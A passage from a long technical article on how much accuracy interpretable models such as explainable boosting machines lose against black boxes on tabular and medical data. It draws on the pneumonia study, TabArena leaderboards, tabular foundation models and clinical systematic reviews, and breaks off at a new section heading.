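The algorithm first sorts the values of each feature into bins. It then grows a shallow tree that uses only the first feature, say age, multiplies the tree's output by a small number called the learning rate, and adds the result to the age curve. It fits the next tree to the remaining errors, using only the second feature. After the last feature, it returns to age and repeats the cycle many times. Because every tree for age depends on age alone, the software can add them into one table with a value for each bin, which is the age curve.

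In ordinary gradient boosting, each tree searches for the most useful feature. Explainable boosting machines instead rotate through the features, because medical features overlap. Older patients tend to have more diseases, for example, and an algorithm that finished the age curve first would attribute the whole shared effect of age and disease count to age. Taking tiny steps on each feature in turn divides the shared effect between them, so the order of the features doesn't matter. The software also repeats the procedure on resampled data and averages the results. Since February 2024, its default settings have mixed the rotation with some greedy steps and smoothed the curves. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation, this can improve accuracy but may change the curves.

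The algorithm adds pairs of features after it has fitted the single-feature curves. It freezes those curves and computes the errors they leave, as Caruana (2020) outlines in a lecture. A quick approximate method called FAST then ranks all possible pairs by how well each would explain those errors. The analyst decides how many to keep, and the algorithm boosts these in rotation as before. The pneumonia model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs among its 46 features.

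### What the form cannot express

A surface for two features can model the two drugs that cancel out each other's side effects, but it may not be enough when there is a third drug. For example, patients might fall ill if they take exactly one or all three of drugs A, B and C, but stay well if they take none or two. A tree with three levels of questions and eight leaves makes no errors on this pattern.

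An additive model with pairs can't do better than chance. For each combination of drugs A and B, some patients also take C and some don't, and exactly one of these two groups takes an odd number of drugs. Each value of the model's term for A and B therefore occurs equally often among the four odd combinations and the four even ones. The same holds for every other pair and for every single drug. So whatever the model's terms look like, its log-odds add up to the same total for the odd combinations as for the even ones, and it cannot give all the patients who fall ill a higher risk than those who stay well. If all eight combinations are equally common, its best prediction is a 50% risk for everyone.

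Few medical patterns are likely to be this hard for an additive model. If only patients who take all three drugs fall ill, an additive model can rank them above everyone else just by counting the drugs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) includes an intermediate case, an artificial dataset in which one feature follows a different curve depending on whether each of two others is positive or negative. An EBM without pairs explained 48% of the variation in the outcome, an EBM with pairs explained 71%, and a model designed for such patterns explained 99%. How much accuracy models lose in practice by stopping at pairs depends on how often real tables contain strong interactions among three or more features, which can only be determined from real data.

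### Pneumonia and the asthma pattern

The best-known medical test of GAMs is by Caruana and colleagues, several of whom had developed the version with pairwise interactions. They used records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. The 46 features covered medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. The aim was to identify high-risk patients to admit to hospital and low-risk patients to treat at home. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

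A second problem was much larger: predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It had 195,901 training patients, 100,823 test patients from the following year, and 3,956 features. The AUCs were:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
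| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GAM with pairs scored 0.008 higher than the better black box on pneumonia and 0.0002 lower on readmission. Logistic regression trailed the boosted trees by 0.006 on pneumonia and 0.031 on readmission, so an analyst who considered it the only interpretable model would have found a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy that the GAM did not have.

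Most of the GAM's lead over logistic regression on the pneumonia data seems to come from the shape of its curves. The logistic regression used age and laboratory values grouped into ranges that medical experts chose, such as 69 to 72 years. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GAM with pairs the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its 0.014 lead.

The pneumonia result is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. The test set contained roughly 470 deaths, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.01. Differences between models tested on the same patients are less noisy than that, but a difference of 0.008 could still be partly luck. Caruana and colleagues also don't describe how they tuned the forest or the boosted trees. The table omits a neural network from an earlier project, whose AUC on these data was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. That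 would put it level with the GAM with pairs, or slightly ahead. On another pneumonia dataset, the network's lead over logistic regression was much larger, 0.86 against 0.77, but Caruana and colleagues report no GAM for that dataset.

The study's most famous finding comes from the earlier project, in the mid-1990s. The researchers had hoped to try their most accurate model, the neural network, in a clinical trial. But a rule-learning program trained on one of the pneumonia datasets produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to treat at home would have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive.

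The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they worried about what else the network might have learned. For instance, pregnant women might also receive more intensive treatment, and nobody could check whether the network rated them as low-risk for that reason. So the researchers chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight for asthma, and gave up about 0.02 in AUC for a model they could inspect.

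Two decades later, the GAM learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is again earlier and more intensive care. The heart rate curve led them to discover that the database had no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because it recorded every normal rate as zero.

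Testing accuracy on these records could not have revealed the asthma problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care as the training patients, so predicting a lower risk for asthmatics was correct for them, and deleting the asthma term would probably reduce the AUC. The models predicted who would die given the treatment they received, but the hospital needed to know who would die if sent home. As in Rudin's electrical grid project, comparing scores does not show the benefit of reading the model.

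Finding the error is also easier than repairing it. An analyst can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But few asthmatics in the data went without intensive care, so the analyst can't estimate from the data how much to raise the risk and has to get the number from a doctor.

A GAM also does not always make such patterns visible. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) points out that if the analyst added a feature closely correlated with asthma and retrained the model, asthma would probably appear to raise the risk. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), which includes the same pneumonia records among its ten datasets, reports that different ways of fitting a GAM can lead to different insights. In Caruana and colleagues' comparison, a GAM made of splines missed detail in the age curve and was closer in accuracy to logistic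 regression than to the GAM with pairs.

### Seven additive models against seven others

Two datasets are weak evidence about tabular data in general. A group of information-systems researchers has run the comparison on more, first in *GAM(E) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) and then in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Business & Information Systems Engineering*. The second study was larger and compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. It used cross-validation and searched extensively for good model settings, which took 68,500 model runs. The search answers a common objection to such comparisons, that the researchers tuned only the models they favoured.

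Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data, and that it is a misconception that only black boxes can be highly accurate. Both conclusions reject only the claim that a black box wins on every dataset. They would still hold if a black box won on most of the 20 datasets and performed better on average.

According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the six "commonly used" models in the 2022 study were logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, two versions of gradient boosting and a neural network. The first two are interpretable. A GAM can beat most of these models and still be less accurate than the strongest black box.

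The results in *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) illustrate how much the gap between additive models and black boxes depends on which black box is used. Zhao and Welsch randomly split each of six datasets into training and test cases 1,000 times and averaged the AUCs. XGBoost is a widely used gradient-boosting program.

| Dataset | EBM without pairs | Random forest | XGBoost | XGBoost minus EBM |
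|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (Pima) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.866 | 0.011 |
| Breast cancer | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.001 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.013 |
| German credit | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.023 |
| Income (Adult) | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.928 | 0.007 |
| Bank marketing | 0.807 | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.014 |

The EBM beats the random forest on four of the six datasets, so "no strict trade-off" would be a fair summary of that comparison. But it loses to XGBoost on all six, by just over 0.01 on average. Zhao and Welsch tuned XGBoost but ran the EBM with default settings and no pairwise interactions, so a tuned EBM with interactions would probably have come closer.

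Some members of Kruschel's group found a similar or smaller gap in intensive care. In *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* (Bohlen, Rosenberger et al., 2024), interpretable models had AUCs 0.002 to 0.009 lower than the best black boxes.

### Changing the terms of the sum

Several papers from 2026 change what an additive model may contain, either to make it easier to read or to recover the accuracy it still loses to black boxes. In each case, the people who designed the method also chose the datasets and the settings for the competing methods, which tends to favor the new method. Benchmarks by outside groups, such as TabArena, are a better guide to how EBMs rank.

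FlagGAM, Zhao and Welsch's own method, makes the curves simpler. For each laboratory value, it keeps at most one low and one high cut-off, such as bilirubin of at least 5.94 mg/dL, and adds a weight for each cut-off that a patient crosses. This simplification reduces accuracy. On the six datasets above, FlagGAM's AUC is 0.004 to 0.040 lower than XGBoost's. The average gap is 0.021, nearly twice the EBM's.

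FlagGAM copes better with incomplete records because a missing value crosses no cut-off. When Zhao and Welsch deleted half the values in the test sets of three datasets, FlagGAM lost 0.039 in AUC on average, compared with 0.056 for XGBoost and 0.109 for the random forest. Subtracting each dataset's loss from its original AUC puts FlagGAM slightly ahead of XGBoost on income and bank marketing, but still behind on heart disease. A hospital that tests models on data more complete than its daily records could therefore overestimate the benefit of a black box. But Zhao and Welsch deleted values at random, whereas doctors often skip a test because the patient looks well.

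The surfaces for pairs of features can also be simpler. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that an EBM's surfaces are often so irregular that nobody can check them against medical knowledge. Koike's bivariate additive model allows each pair only a single smooth hill or valley and learns which pairs to use. With 15 of these pair terms, it reached an AUC of 0.912 on income and 0.824 on diabetes, compared with 0.929 and 0.831 for an EBM with pairs. On a third classification task, predicting survival on the Titanic, the two models' results were too close to show which was better.

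Koike's most striking result is for hourly bicycle rentals, a numerical outcome. The typical error was 100 rentals for an EBM without feature pairs, 66 for the model with 15 hills and valleys, and 49 for an EBM with feature pairs. When interactions are strong, as they are here, including them even crudely improves accuracy more than fitting detailed curves for single features.

Another way to include interactions is to give one feature several curves, as the conditionally additive local model (CALM) does in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*. For example, bicycle rentals peak at the morning and evening commute on working days but around midday on days off, so CALM fits a separate hour-of-day curve for each kind of day. The algorithm first trains XGBoost and uses it to find the conditions under which a feature's effect changes,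 then fits the curves to the original data. If a curve depends on two conditions, such as a working day in the second year, the model represents an interaction among three features that no sum of pairwise terms can represent.

CALM's developers tested it on 10 classification datasets without tuning any model to each one. On five of them, XGBoost was no more accurate than an additive model without pairs. On the other five, CALM closed a median of 31% of the gap between that additive model and XGBoost. CALM can express interactions among three features, but it tied with an EBM with pairs on seven of the ten datasets and lost on three, which suggests that such interactions mattered little in these datasets. CALM did less well on numerical outcomes, where XGBoost beat it on 11 of 14 datasets.

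Tabular foundation models offer another way to find interactions. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabDistill, a method that uses TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. TabDistill hides different combinations of features from TabPFN and records how its predictions change. If hiding age and blood pressure together changes a prediction by more or less than the sum of the two separate changes, the features interact. TabDistill repeats this for many rows and adds the most frequent interactions to an EBM. TabPFN plays no part in the final predictions, so a reader can still follow every term, although an interaction among three features is hard to draw.

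Jia, Caruana and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing which interactions to include in an EBM, using 44 small classification datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features. They ranked the methods by the F1 score of the resulting EBM. TabDistill had an average rank of 3.05, compared with 3.81 for FAST, the EBM's usual method. The choice of method mattered most when the EBM could include only a few interactions.

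The improved EBM was compared with black boxes only on numerical outcomes. Among six models, TabPFN had the best average rank, 1.63, followed by the EBM with TabDistill's interactions at 2.26 and XGBoost at 3.30. So an additive model can beat boosted trees on small tables and still lose to TabPFN, the foundation model used to choose its interactions. Ranks don't measure the size of these differences, since a model that comes second by 0.001 on every dataset has the same rank as one that comes second by 0.1.

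## How large is the gap across general tabular benchmarks?

Studies of two, six or 20 datasets leave open whether the gaps they found are typical of tabular data in general. In 2022, researchers examined this question using all 90 binary classification datasets in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks (PMLB), a public collection of real and simulated tables from many fields. On each dataset, they compared the best of several black boxes with the best of several small transparent models.

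### Ninety datasets and a limit of seven

The transparent models were decision trees with at most seven leaves, logistic regressions with at most seven coefficients, and sets of at most seven if-then rules. The limit came from psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines, which draw a curved boundary between the two classes. The researchers trained on three quarters of each dataset, tuned every model by cross-validation, and measured F1 and accuracy on the remaining quarter.

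The best black box had a higher F1 score than the best transparent model on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%). On the other 28, a transparent model did at least as well. Across all 90 datasets, each kind of black box ranked significantly above each kind of transparent model.

The difference in accuracy was small on most datasets. On a few the black box was much more accurate, and on a few others a transparent model was. The average gap is therefore a poor guide for a new dataset, where a seven-leaf tree will probably lose little accuracy but could lose a lot. The gap tended to be larger when no straight boundary separated the classes well, but fitting both kinds of model is a more reliable check.

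The study's design affects these numbers. Seven elements is a strict limit, and the researchers counted an unrestricted tree or rule set as a black box only if it had more than 50. A tree with 15 leaves, which many doctors could follow, was counted in neither group. The study also left out the strongest models of both kinds, GAMs among the transparent models and gradient boosting among the black boxes. Some of the largest gaps may come from simulated tables, which can contain artificial puzzles like the one with three drugs. Some of the negative gaps may be due to chance, since a dataset with 200 rows has a test set of only 50, and a single row then changes the accuracy by two percentage points.

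### Training a small model on a black box's predictions

The same researchers tried to narrow the gap by training small models on the best black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes, which can remove noise. Suppose the training data contain five similar patients whose true risk of death is 20%, but three of them died. A tree fitted to the outcomes might use one of its seven leaves to predict death for this group. A forest also draws on slightly less similar patients, so it would probably predict survival for all five. A tree trained on the forest's predictions could then use that leaf for a more useful distinction.

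Across the 90 datasets, small models trained this way scored slightly better than those trained on the outcomes (p = 0.003). The benefit was clear on datasets where the black box had outperformed the transparent models. Where a transparent model had already done as well or better, the difference was not significant (p = 0.20), as one would expect if the black box had found no additional useful patterns.

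Part of the benefit may come from RuleFit, one of two extra methods in the group trained on predictions. RuleFit is a linear model that can use if-then rules as features, so it can represent both sums and interactions, which none of the other small models does well. It might therefore have scored better even when trained on the real outcomes. The improvement was modest, and a few datasets still had very large gaps.

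A small model trained this way makes the predictions itself, unlike the explanations Rudin criticizes, so the hospital can discard the black box after training.

### Which transparent model should represent the others?

The accuracy gap depends on the best transparent model for each dataset, and nobody can name that model in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* used the PMLB collection too, but left out the simulated tables and compared seven interpretable classifiers on 79 real datasets. Besides greedy trees and GOSDT, these were:

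- logistic regression,
- the EBM,
- IGANN, a GAM that learns its curves with neural networks,
- naive Bayes, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence,
- nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases.

The models' scores overlapped heavily, and their ranking changed from one dataset to the next. For numerical outcomes, however, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, consistently ranked at the top.

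The comparison includes no random forest, boosted trees or large neural network, so it cannot measure the accuracy gap, but it suggests how other studies might get the gap wrong. In an invented example with two datasets, a black box has AUCs of 0.85 and 0.87, a decision tree 0.80 and 0.86, and a logistic regression 0.84 and 0.82. A study that used only the tree or only the regression would report an average gap of 0.03. An analyst who tried both and kept the better one for each dataset would lose only 0.01. If the ranking of transparent models does change between datasets, a study that includes just one of them will usually overstate the gap.

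### TabArena

PMLB shares a weakness with most older collections: its compilers gathered many datasets without checking whether each one represents a prediction problem that somebody has. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked for this when they built *TabArena*. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51, of which 38 are classification problems and 13 have numerical outcomes. Each had to come from a real application and have between 500 and 250,000 training rows. They rejected duplicates, tables derived from images, tables generated by a formula, and tables in which earlier processing had leaked the answer into the features. Only 39 of the 300 datasets in one earlier benchmark met the criteria.

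TabArena is also a public leaderboard to which developers can submit new models. At its launch it covered 16 kinds of model, most of them in three versions. The "default" version uses the settings that come with the software. For the "tuned" version, the benchmark tries 200 more random settings and keeps the one that does best in cross-validation. The "tuned and ensembled" version is a weighted average of models with different settings.

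TabArena tested the explainable boosting machine fairly. The model's developers supplied the range of settings to try, and its training could run past the one-hour limit for other models, which may have helped it slightly. Some of TabArena's creators disclose that they also develop rival models, including RealMLP, TabICL and TabPFN. The TabArena team publishes its code and results, so others can check the scores.

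### Two ways to read the leaderboard

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Each time two models predict the same test cases, the one with the lower error wins. The ratings are then set so that the difference between two models predicts how often each beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The default random forest always has a rating of 1,000.

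Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a web page that copied the leaderboard in June 2026, rates the EBM at 1272 and the random forest at 1171, both tuned and ensembled. With a 101-point lead, the EBM should win 64% of its comparisons with the forest. LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, is rated 1433 and should beat the EBM 72% of the time. TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, is rated 1673 and should beat the EBM 91% of the time.

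Like ranks, Elo ignores the size of each win. TabArena therefore also reports improvability, which is the percentage by which the lowest error that any model achieved on a dataset is below the error of the model in question:

improvability = (error − lowest error) / error × 100%

The published figure is an average over datasets. For two-class problems the error is 1 − AUC, so improvability can be converted into AUC. In the 2025 paper, the tuned and ensembled EBM had an improvability of 14.4%. If the best model on some table has an AUC of 0.90, its error is 0.10. An EBM with that improvability has an error of 0.10 / (1 − 0.144) = 0.117, which is an AUC of 0.883. The same calculation gives:

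| Model (tuned and ensembled) | Improvability, 2025 | AUC if the best model has 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 6.4% | 0.893 |
| LightGBM | 8.3% | 0.891 |
| EBM | 14.4% | 0.883 |
| Random forest | 14.9% | 0.882 |
| Linear models | 30.6% | 0.856 |

By this measure, the EBM trailed the strongest individual model by about 0.010 in AUC and matched the random forest. Linear models trailed the strongest model by 0.037.

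The conversion is only a rough guide. If the best AUC is 0.99, an improvability of 14.4% means an AUC gap of less than 0.002. The average also mixes AUC with the error measures used for problems with more than two classes and for numerical outcomes. The "best model" differs between datasets and is chosen after the results are known, which is why even RealMLP falls short by 6.4%.

### Classification alone

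The overall ratings understate how well the EBM does at classification. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reprints the full 99-entry leaderboard as of late October 2026 to show where its own foundation model stands, and lists the 38 classification datasets separately. In the table below, the two foundation models use default settings and the others are tuned and ensembled. The win rates and AUCs come from the two formulas above.

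| Model | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | Improvability | AUC if the best model has 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1929 | 97% | 4.1% | 0.896 |
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 1626 | 87% | 14.0% | 0.884 |
| RealMLP | 1464 | 72% | 17.7% | 0.879 |
| LightGBM | 1416 | 66% | 19.3% | 0.876 |
| XGBoost | 1365 | 59% | 20.1% | 0.875 |
| EBM | 1302 | – | 22.1% | 0.872 |
| Random forest | 1185 | 34% | 25.0% | 0.867 |
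| Linear models | 1070 | 21% | 32.1% | 0.853 |

On these datasets, the EBM, a model made of curves and two-feature surfaces, does better on average than a random forest with the same tuning, and the 95% confidence intervals of their ratings do not overlap. By contrast, DARPA's chart and Breiman's grades both put forests well above readable models in accuracy. The EBM is also close to boosted trees. Its interval overlaps with XGBoost's but not LightGBM's, and the implied difference from LightGBM is 0.004 in AUC.

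The EBM compares less well on the 13 datasets with numerical outcomes, where its rating is 1150, slightly below the forest's 1183 and far below LightGBM's 1515. Codesota puts the loss from full interpretability at about 160 Elo points relative to LightGBM, but that figure combines classification with numerical outcomes. For classification alone, the difference in October was 114.

Tuning changes the order as well. With default settings, the EBM has a classification rating of 1245, compared with 1225 for XGBoost and 1185 for LightGBM. These differences are within the margin of error, so the three models are roughly level. Tuning and ensembling then adds 231 points to LightGBM but only 57 to the EBM. Researchers who use default settings may therefore find no accuracy gap, while those who tune every model find one. Tuning only the black box, as Zhao and Welsch did, widens the gap further. In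 TabArena's ratings, a tuned XGBoost leads a tuned EBM by 72 points and a default EBM by 96.

### A new kind of black box

Tabular foundation models hold the top 20 places for classification in Cheng and colleagues' table. The best model of any other kind, RealMLP, is 21st, and the EBM is 53rd.

Unlike everything else on the leaderboard, which learns only from the hospital's own table, a foundation model has already been trained on a huge number of other tables, most of them artificial. *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026) describes this training for Neuralk-AI's own models. A program draws a random network of variables in which each variable is a noisy function of others. It turns some of the variables into features and one into the outcome, then generates rows. The foundation model is given some of these rows with their outcomes and has to predict the outcomes of the rest.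 Training repeats this with new random tables until the model predicts well on tables that were not in its training data.

To use the model, the hospital gives it the records of past patients, with their outcomes, together with the records of new patients. The model returns predictions directly, and none of its internal weights change. In mathematical terms, it approximates

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

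D is the table of past patients, x* is the new patient's features, y* is the unknown outcome, and φ is a process that could have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, giving more weight to those that fit the past patients well. If a table has only 200 patients and deaths jump by chance at age 61, an EBM's age curve may include part of that jump. If such jumps were rare in the artificial tables, this one will have little effect on the foundation model's predictions. The advantage depends on how closely the real table resembles the artificial ones.

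Nobody can read a foundation model such as Seldon, the larger of Neuralk's two open models. It has 213 million parameters, none specific to the hospital's patients, and each prediction depends on all the past records it receives. Foundation models can also miss some patterns. Neuralk tested ten of them on an artificial pattern like the three-drug puzzle, but with eight yes-or-no features. The outcome depended on whether an odd number of the features were present. Three models reached the best possible accuracy of 95.4%, a fourth came close, and the other six scored between 51% and 67%.

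### How far the best black boxes have moved ahead

Comparing the leaderboard at different dates shows how quickly the standard of comparison has changed. These ratings cover all 51 datasets:

| | 2025 paper | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual model | 1569 (RealMLP) | 1673 (TabPFN-3) | 1957 (Kumo-Tabular) |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 1433 | 1411 |
| EBM | 1292 | 1272 | 1254 |
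| Random forest | 1201 | 1171 | 1173 |
| Best model's lead over the EBM | 277 | 401 | 703 |
| Best model's expected wins against the EBM | 83% | 91% | 98% |

The top-ranked model has changed repeatedly. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that a version of that model ranked first. By late October the leader was Kumo-Tabular, and *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that the strongest tuned trees and ordinary neural networks scored more than 300 points below even the smallest Kumo model. By mid-November a new version of LimiX-2 led with 1998 points. The models can also handle much larger tables. In 2025, TabPFN accepted at most 10,000 training rows, whereas *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, 2026) reports that its successor can use a million. Foundation models also lead BeyondArena, a newer suite of 142 datasets, but that suite includes no EBM for comparison.

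This progress looks larger in Elo than in predictive performance because the new models win almost every comparison, but often by a modest margin. Between the 2025 paper and October 2026, the EBM's average improvability rose from 14.4% to 20.6%, mainly because the best score on each dataset had improved. For an EBM with an AUC of 0.88, an improvability of 14.4% would put the best model at 0.897, and 20.6% would put it at 0.905. The lead over the EBM grew by more than 400 Elo points, but the implied gain in AUC in this example is under 0.01.

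Most of the foundation models' advantage over the EBM probably comes from pretraining rather than from the EBM's readable form. In the classification table, LimiX-2 leads the EBM by 0.024 in AUC, while LightGBM, which can use interactions among any number of features, leads it by only 0.004. The other 0.020 is the difference between two black boxes, LightGBM and LimiX-2. Models trained on a single table lack pretraining, whether or not they are readable. If pretraining is the main cause, readable models might recover some of the difference by learning from foundation models, as the EBM with TabDistill's interactions does.

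For someone choosing a model today, the gap is the same size whatever its cause. TabArena's results broadly support Rudin's 2018 claim about complex classifiers when EBMs are compared with random forests, and nearly support it for boosted trees. They do not support extending the claim to the foundation models of 2026, which beat EBMs on nearly every classification dataset.

### Can anyone read an ensemble of EBMs?

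The EBM with a classification rating of 1302 is an average of several EBMs with different settings. Even the default version is an average, because TabArena trains eight copies of most models, each on seven eighths of the training data, and averages their predictions. Averaging turns readable trees into a black box, which raises the question of whether it does the same to EBMs.

For additive models, averaging does much less harm. Let model k have weight w_k, baseline β_k and curve f_ki for feature i. The weighted average of the models' log-odds is

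Σ_k w_k (β_k + Σ_i f_ki(x_i)) = Σ_k w_k β_k + Σ_i [Σ_k w_k f_ki(x_i)]

The expression in square brackets depends only on feature i, so it is a single curve. Eight age curves average into one, and the result is still a GAM. Trees do not combine this compactly, since merging two seven-leaf trees into one can take 49 leaves, and merging eight can take 7^8, or more than five million.

Ensembles usually average the predicted risks instead of the log-odds, so the result is not exactly additive. If one EBM gives a patient log-odds of −2 and another gives −1, the risks are 11.9% and 26.9%, which average 19.4%. Averaging the log-odds gives −1.5, which is a risk of 18.2%. A hospital that wanted readable curves would have to merge the models on the log-odds scale and test the merged model again, though such a small change would probably have little effect on its AUC. Each EBM also chooses its own pairs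 of features, so the merged model may have more heat maps than most people would study. Eight EBMs with ten pairs each could produce as few as 10 or as many as 80.

A hospital can avoid most of this by using a single configuration. The tuned EBM without further ensembling still has a classification rating of 1268, 83 points above the tuned and ensembled forest. When the best AUC is 0.90, the two EBM versions differ by about 0.001.

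### The models missing from the leaderboard

TabArena has no single decision trees, rule lists or points scores, so its results apply to only some types of transparent models. A person can inspect each part of an EBM with 40 curves and a few dozen surfaces, but a doctor cannot memorize it or work out its predictions at the bedside. For models small enough for that, the broadest evidence here is the 2022 comparison on 90 datasets, and its black boxes did not include boosting or foundation models.

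The linear models on TabArena show roughly how much accuracy a simpler form loses. In classification, their AUC is about 0.02 below the EBM's and about 0.04 below LimiX-2's, again assuming a best AUC of 0.90. A points score has the same additive form but coarser weights and usually fewer features, so it would probably do somewhat worse, unless well-chosen cut-offs let it capture curves that a straight line misses. A seven-leaf tree could do better or worse than a linear model, depending on the table.

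## How large is the gap in medical studies?

PMLB and TabArena cover many fields, and hospital records may differ from their typical dataset. Medicine also has its own studies of the question, because logistic regression has long been the standard method for predicting clinical outcomes and researchers who try a newer algorithm often report how a regression did on the same patients. Most of these studies compare "machine learning" with "logistic regression", which only roughly matches the division between black boxes and transparent models. The "machine learning" group often includes single decision trees, which are transparent, and logistic regression is not always the best transparent model, as the GAMs for pneumonia and readmission showed.

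### Seventy-one studies from 2016 and 2017

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reviews clinical studies published between January 2016 and August 2017 that used both logistic regression and a machine-learning algorithm. Of the 927 articles found, 71 qualified. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate features. Fifty-eight studies reported the AUCs needed for a comparison, and because most had tried several algorithms, there were 282 comparisons.

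The reviewers checked each comparison for five possible sources of bias, such as an unclear or flawed test procedure or the use of different features for the two methods. They judged 145 comparisons free of all five and called these low-risk. The other 137 had at least one of these problems or were reported in too little detail to rule one out.

Differences in AUC between machine learning and logistic regression were measured on the scale ln[AUC / (1 − AUC)], the log-odds of the AUC, because the AUC cannot exceed 1 and gains near the top are harder to achieve. The average difference was 0.00 in comparisons at low risk of bias, while machine learning led by 0.34 in those at high risk. If a logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, a lead of 0.34 on this scale corresponds to an AUC of 0.85. The apparent advantage of machine learning came entirely from the comparisons with possible flaws.

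However, the estimate of no difference in the low-risk comparisons had a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, that interval corresponds to an average machine-learning AUC between 0.77 and 0.83. The gap between linear models and boosted trees on TabArena, about 0.02, is small enough to fit within this interval. The review is good evidence against a large average advantage for machine learning, but it could not have detected a small one.

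Neither machine learning nor logistic regression was at its strongest in these studies. Single classification trees were the most common machine-learning method, used in 30 of the 71 studies. They scored worse than the other algorithms, so counting them as machine learning lowered its average. Most of the neural networks had only one hidden layer. The logistic regressions were also basic. Only seven studies checked for nonlinear effects, and 63 did not mention interactions. Christodoulou and colleagues did not count GAMs as machine learning, so their review provides little evidence of how GAMs would have done.

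The review also provides little evidence about calibration, which 56 of its 71 studies did not address. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that the review did not investigate why results differed between studies, so the cause could be the algorithms, the data or the way researchers tuned the models. They expect logistic regression to do well on typical clinical tables, which tend to be noisy and moderate in size, with a few features that have nearly linear effects. They think better data would improve clinical predictions more than complex models would.

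### Newer reviews that find little or no gap

The 2019 review is now mostly of historical interest because its search ended more than nine years ago. Several reviews from 2025 and 2026 have repeated the comparison for single diseases or outcomes.

*Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) pooled 14 studies. The average AUC was 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.76 for the best machine-learning model in each study. The difference on the log-odds scale was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37. Starting from an AUC of 0.75, that interval runs from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.06 with machine learning, so the result is compatible with no gap or a fairly large one. Three quarters of the 28 studies in the wider review were at high risk of bias, and none assessed calibration.

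A much larger review, *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), found 90 studies that predicted preterm birth, low birthweight for gestational age, or stillbirth from routine clinical data. It compared the best machine-learning model with the best logistic regression within each study that reported both. The difference in AUC was not significant for preterm birth (p = 0.07) or low birthweight (p = 0.31), but machine learning had the higher AUC for stillbirth (p = 0.03).

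This procedure gives machine learning a slight advantage. Of the 1,439 models in the 90 studies, 1,163 used machine learning, and the best score from many attempts is more likely to be partly due to luck than the best score from a few. Almost all the studies were also at high risk of bias, and Zhang and colleagues saw signs that researchers had published favourable results selectively. Both problems make the two null results more convincing and the result for stillbirth, which only 12 of the 90 studies covered, less convincing.

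Other reviews average the two kinds of model separately, so the averages come from different patients and are harder to compare. *Risk prediction models for inadequate bowel preparation before colonoscopy* gives a pooled AUC of 0.75 for 13 machine-learning models and 0.76 for 18 others, mostly logistic regressions. *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension*, a review of reviews, lists one review in which traditional models averaged 0.75 and machine-learning models 0.76, and another in which they averaged 0.78 and 0.82 respectively. The studies differed so much in patients and methods that a gap of 0.04 could easily be due to the populations each kind of model was tested on.

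### Where black boxes come out ahead

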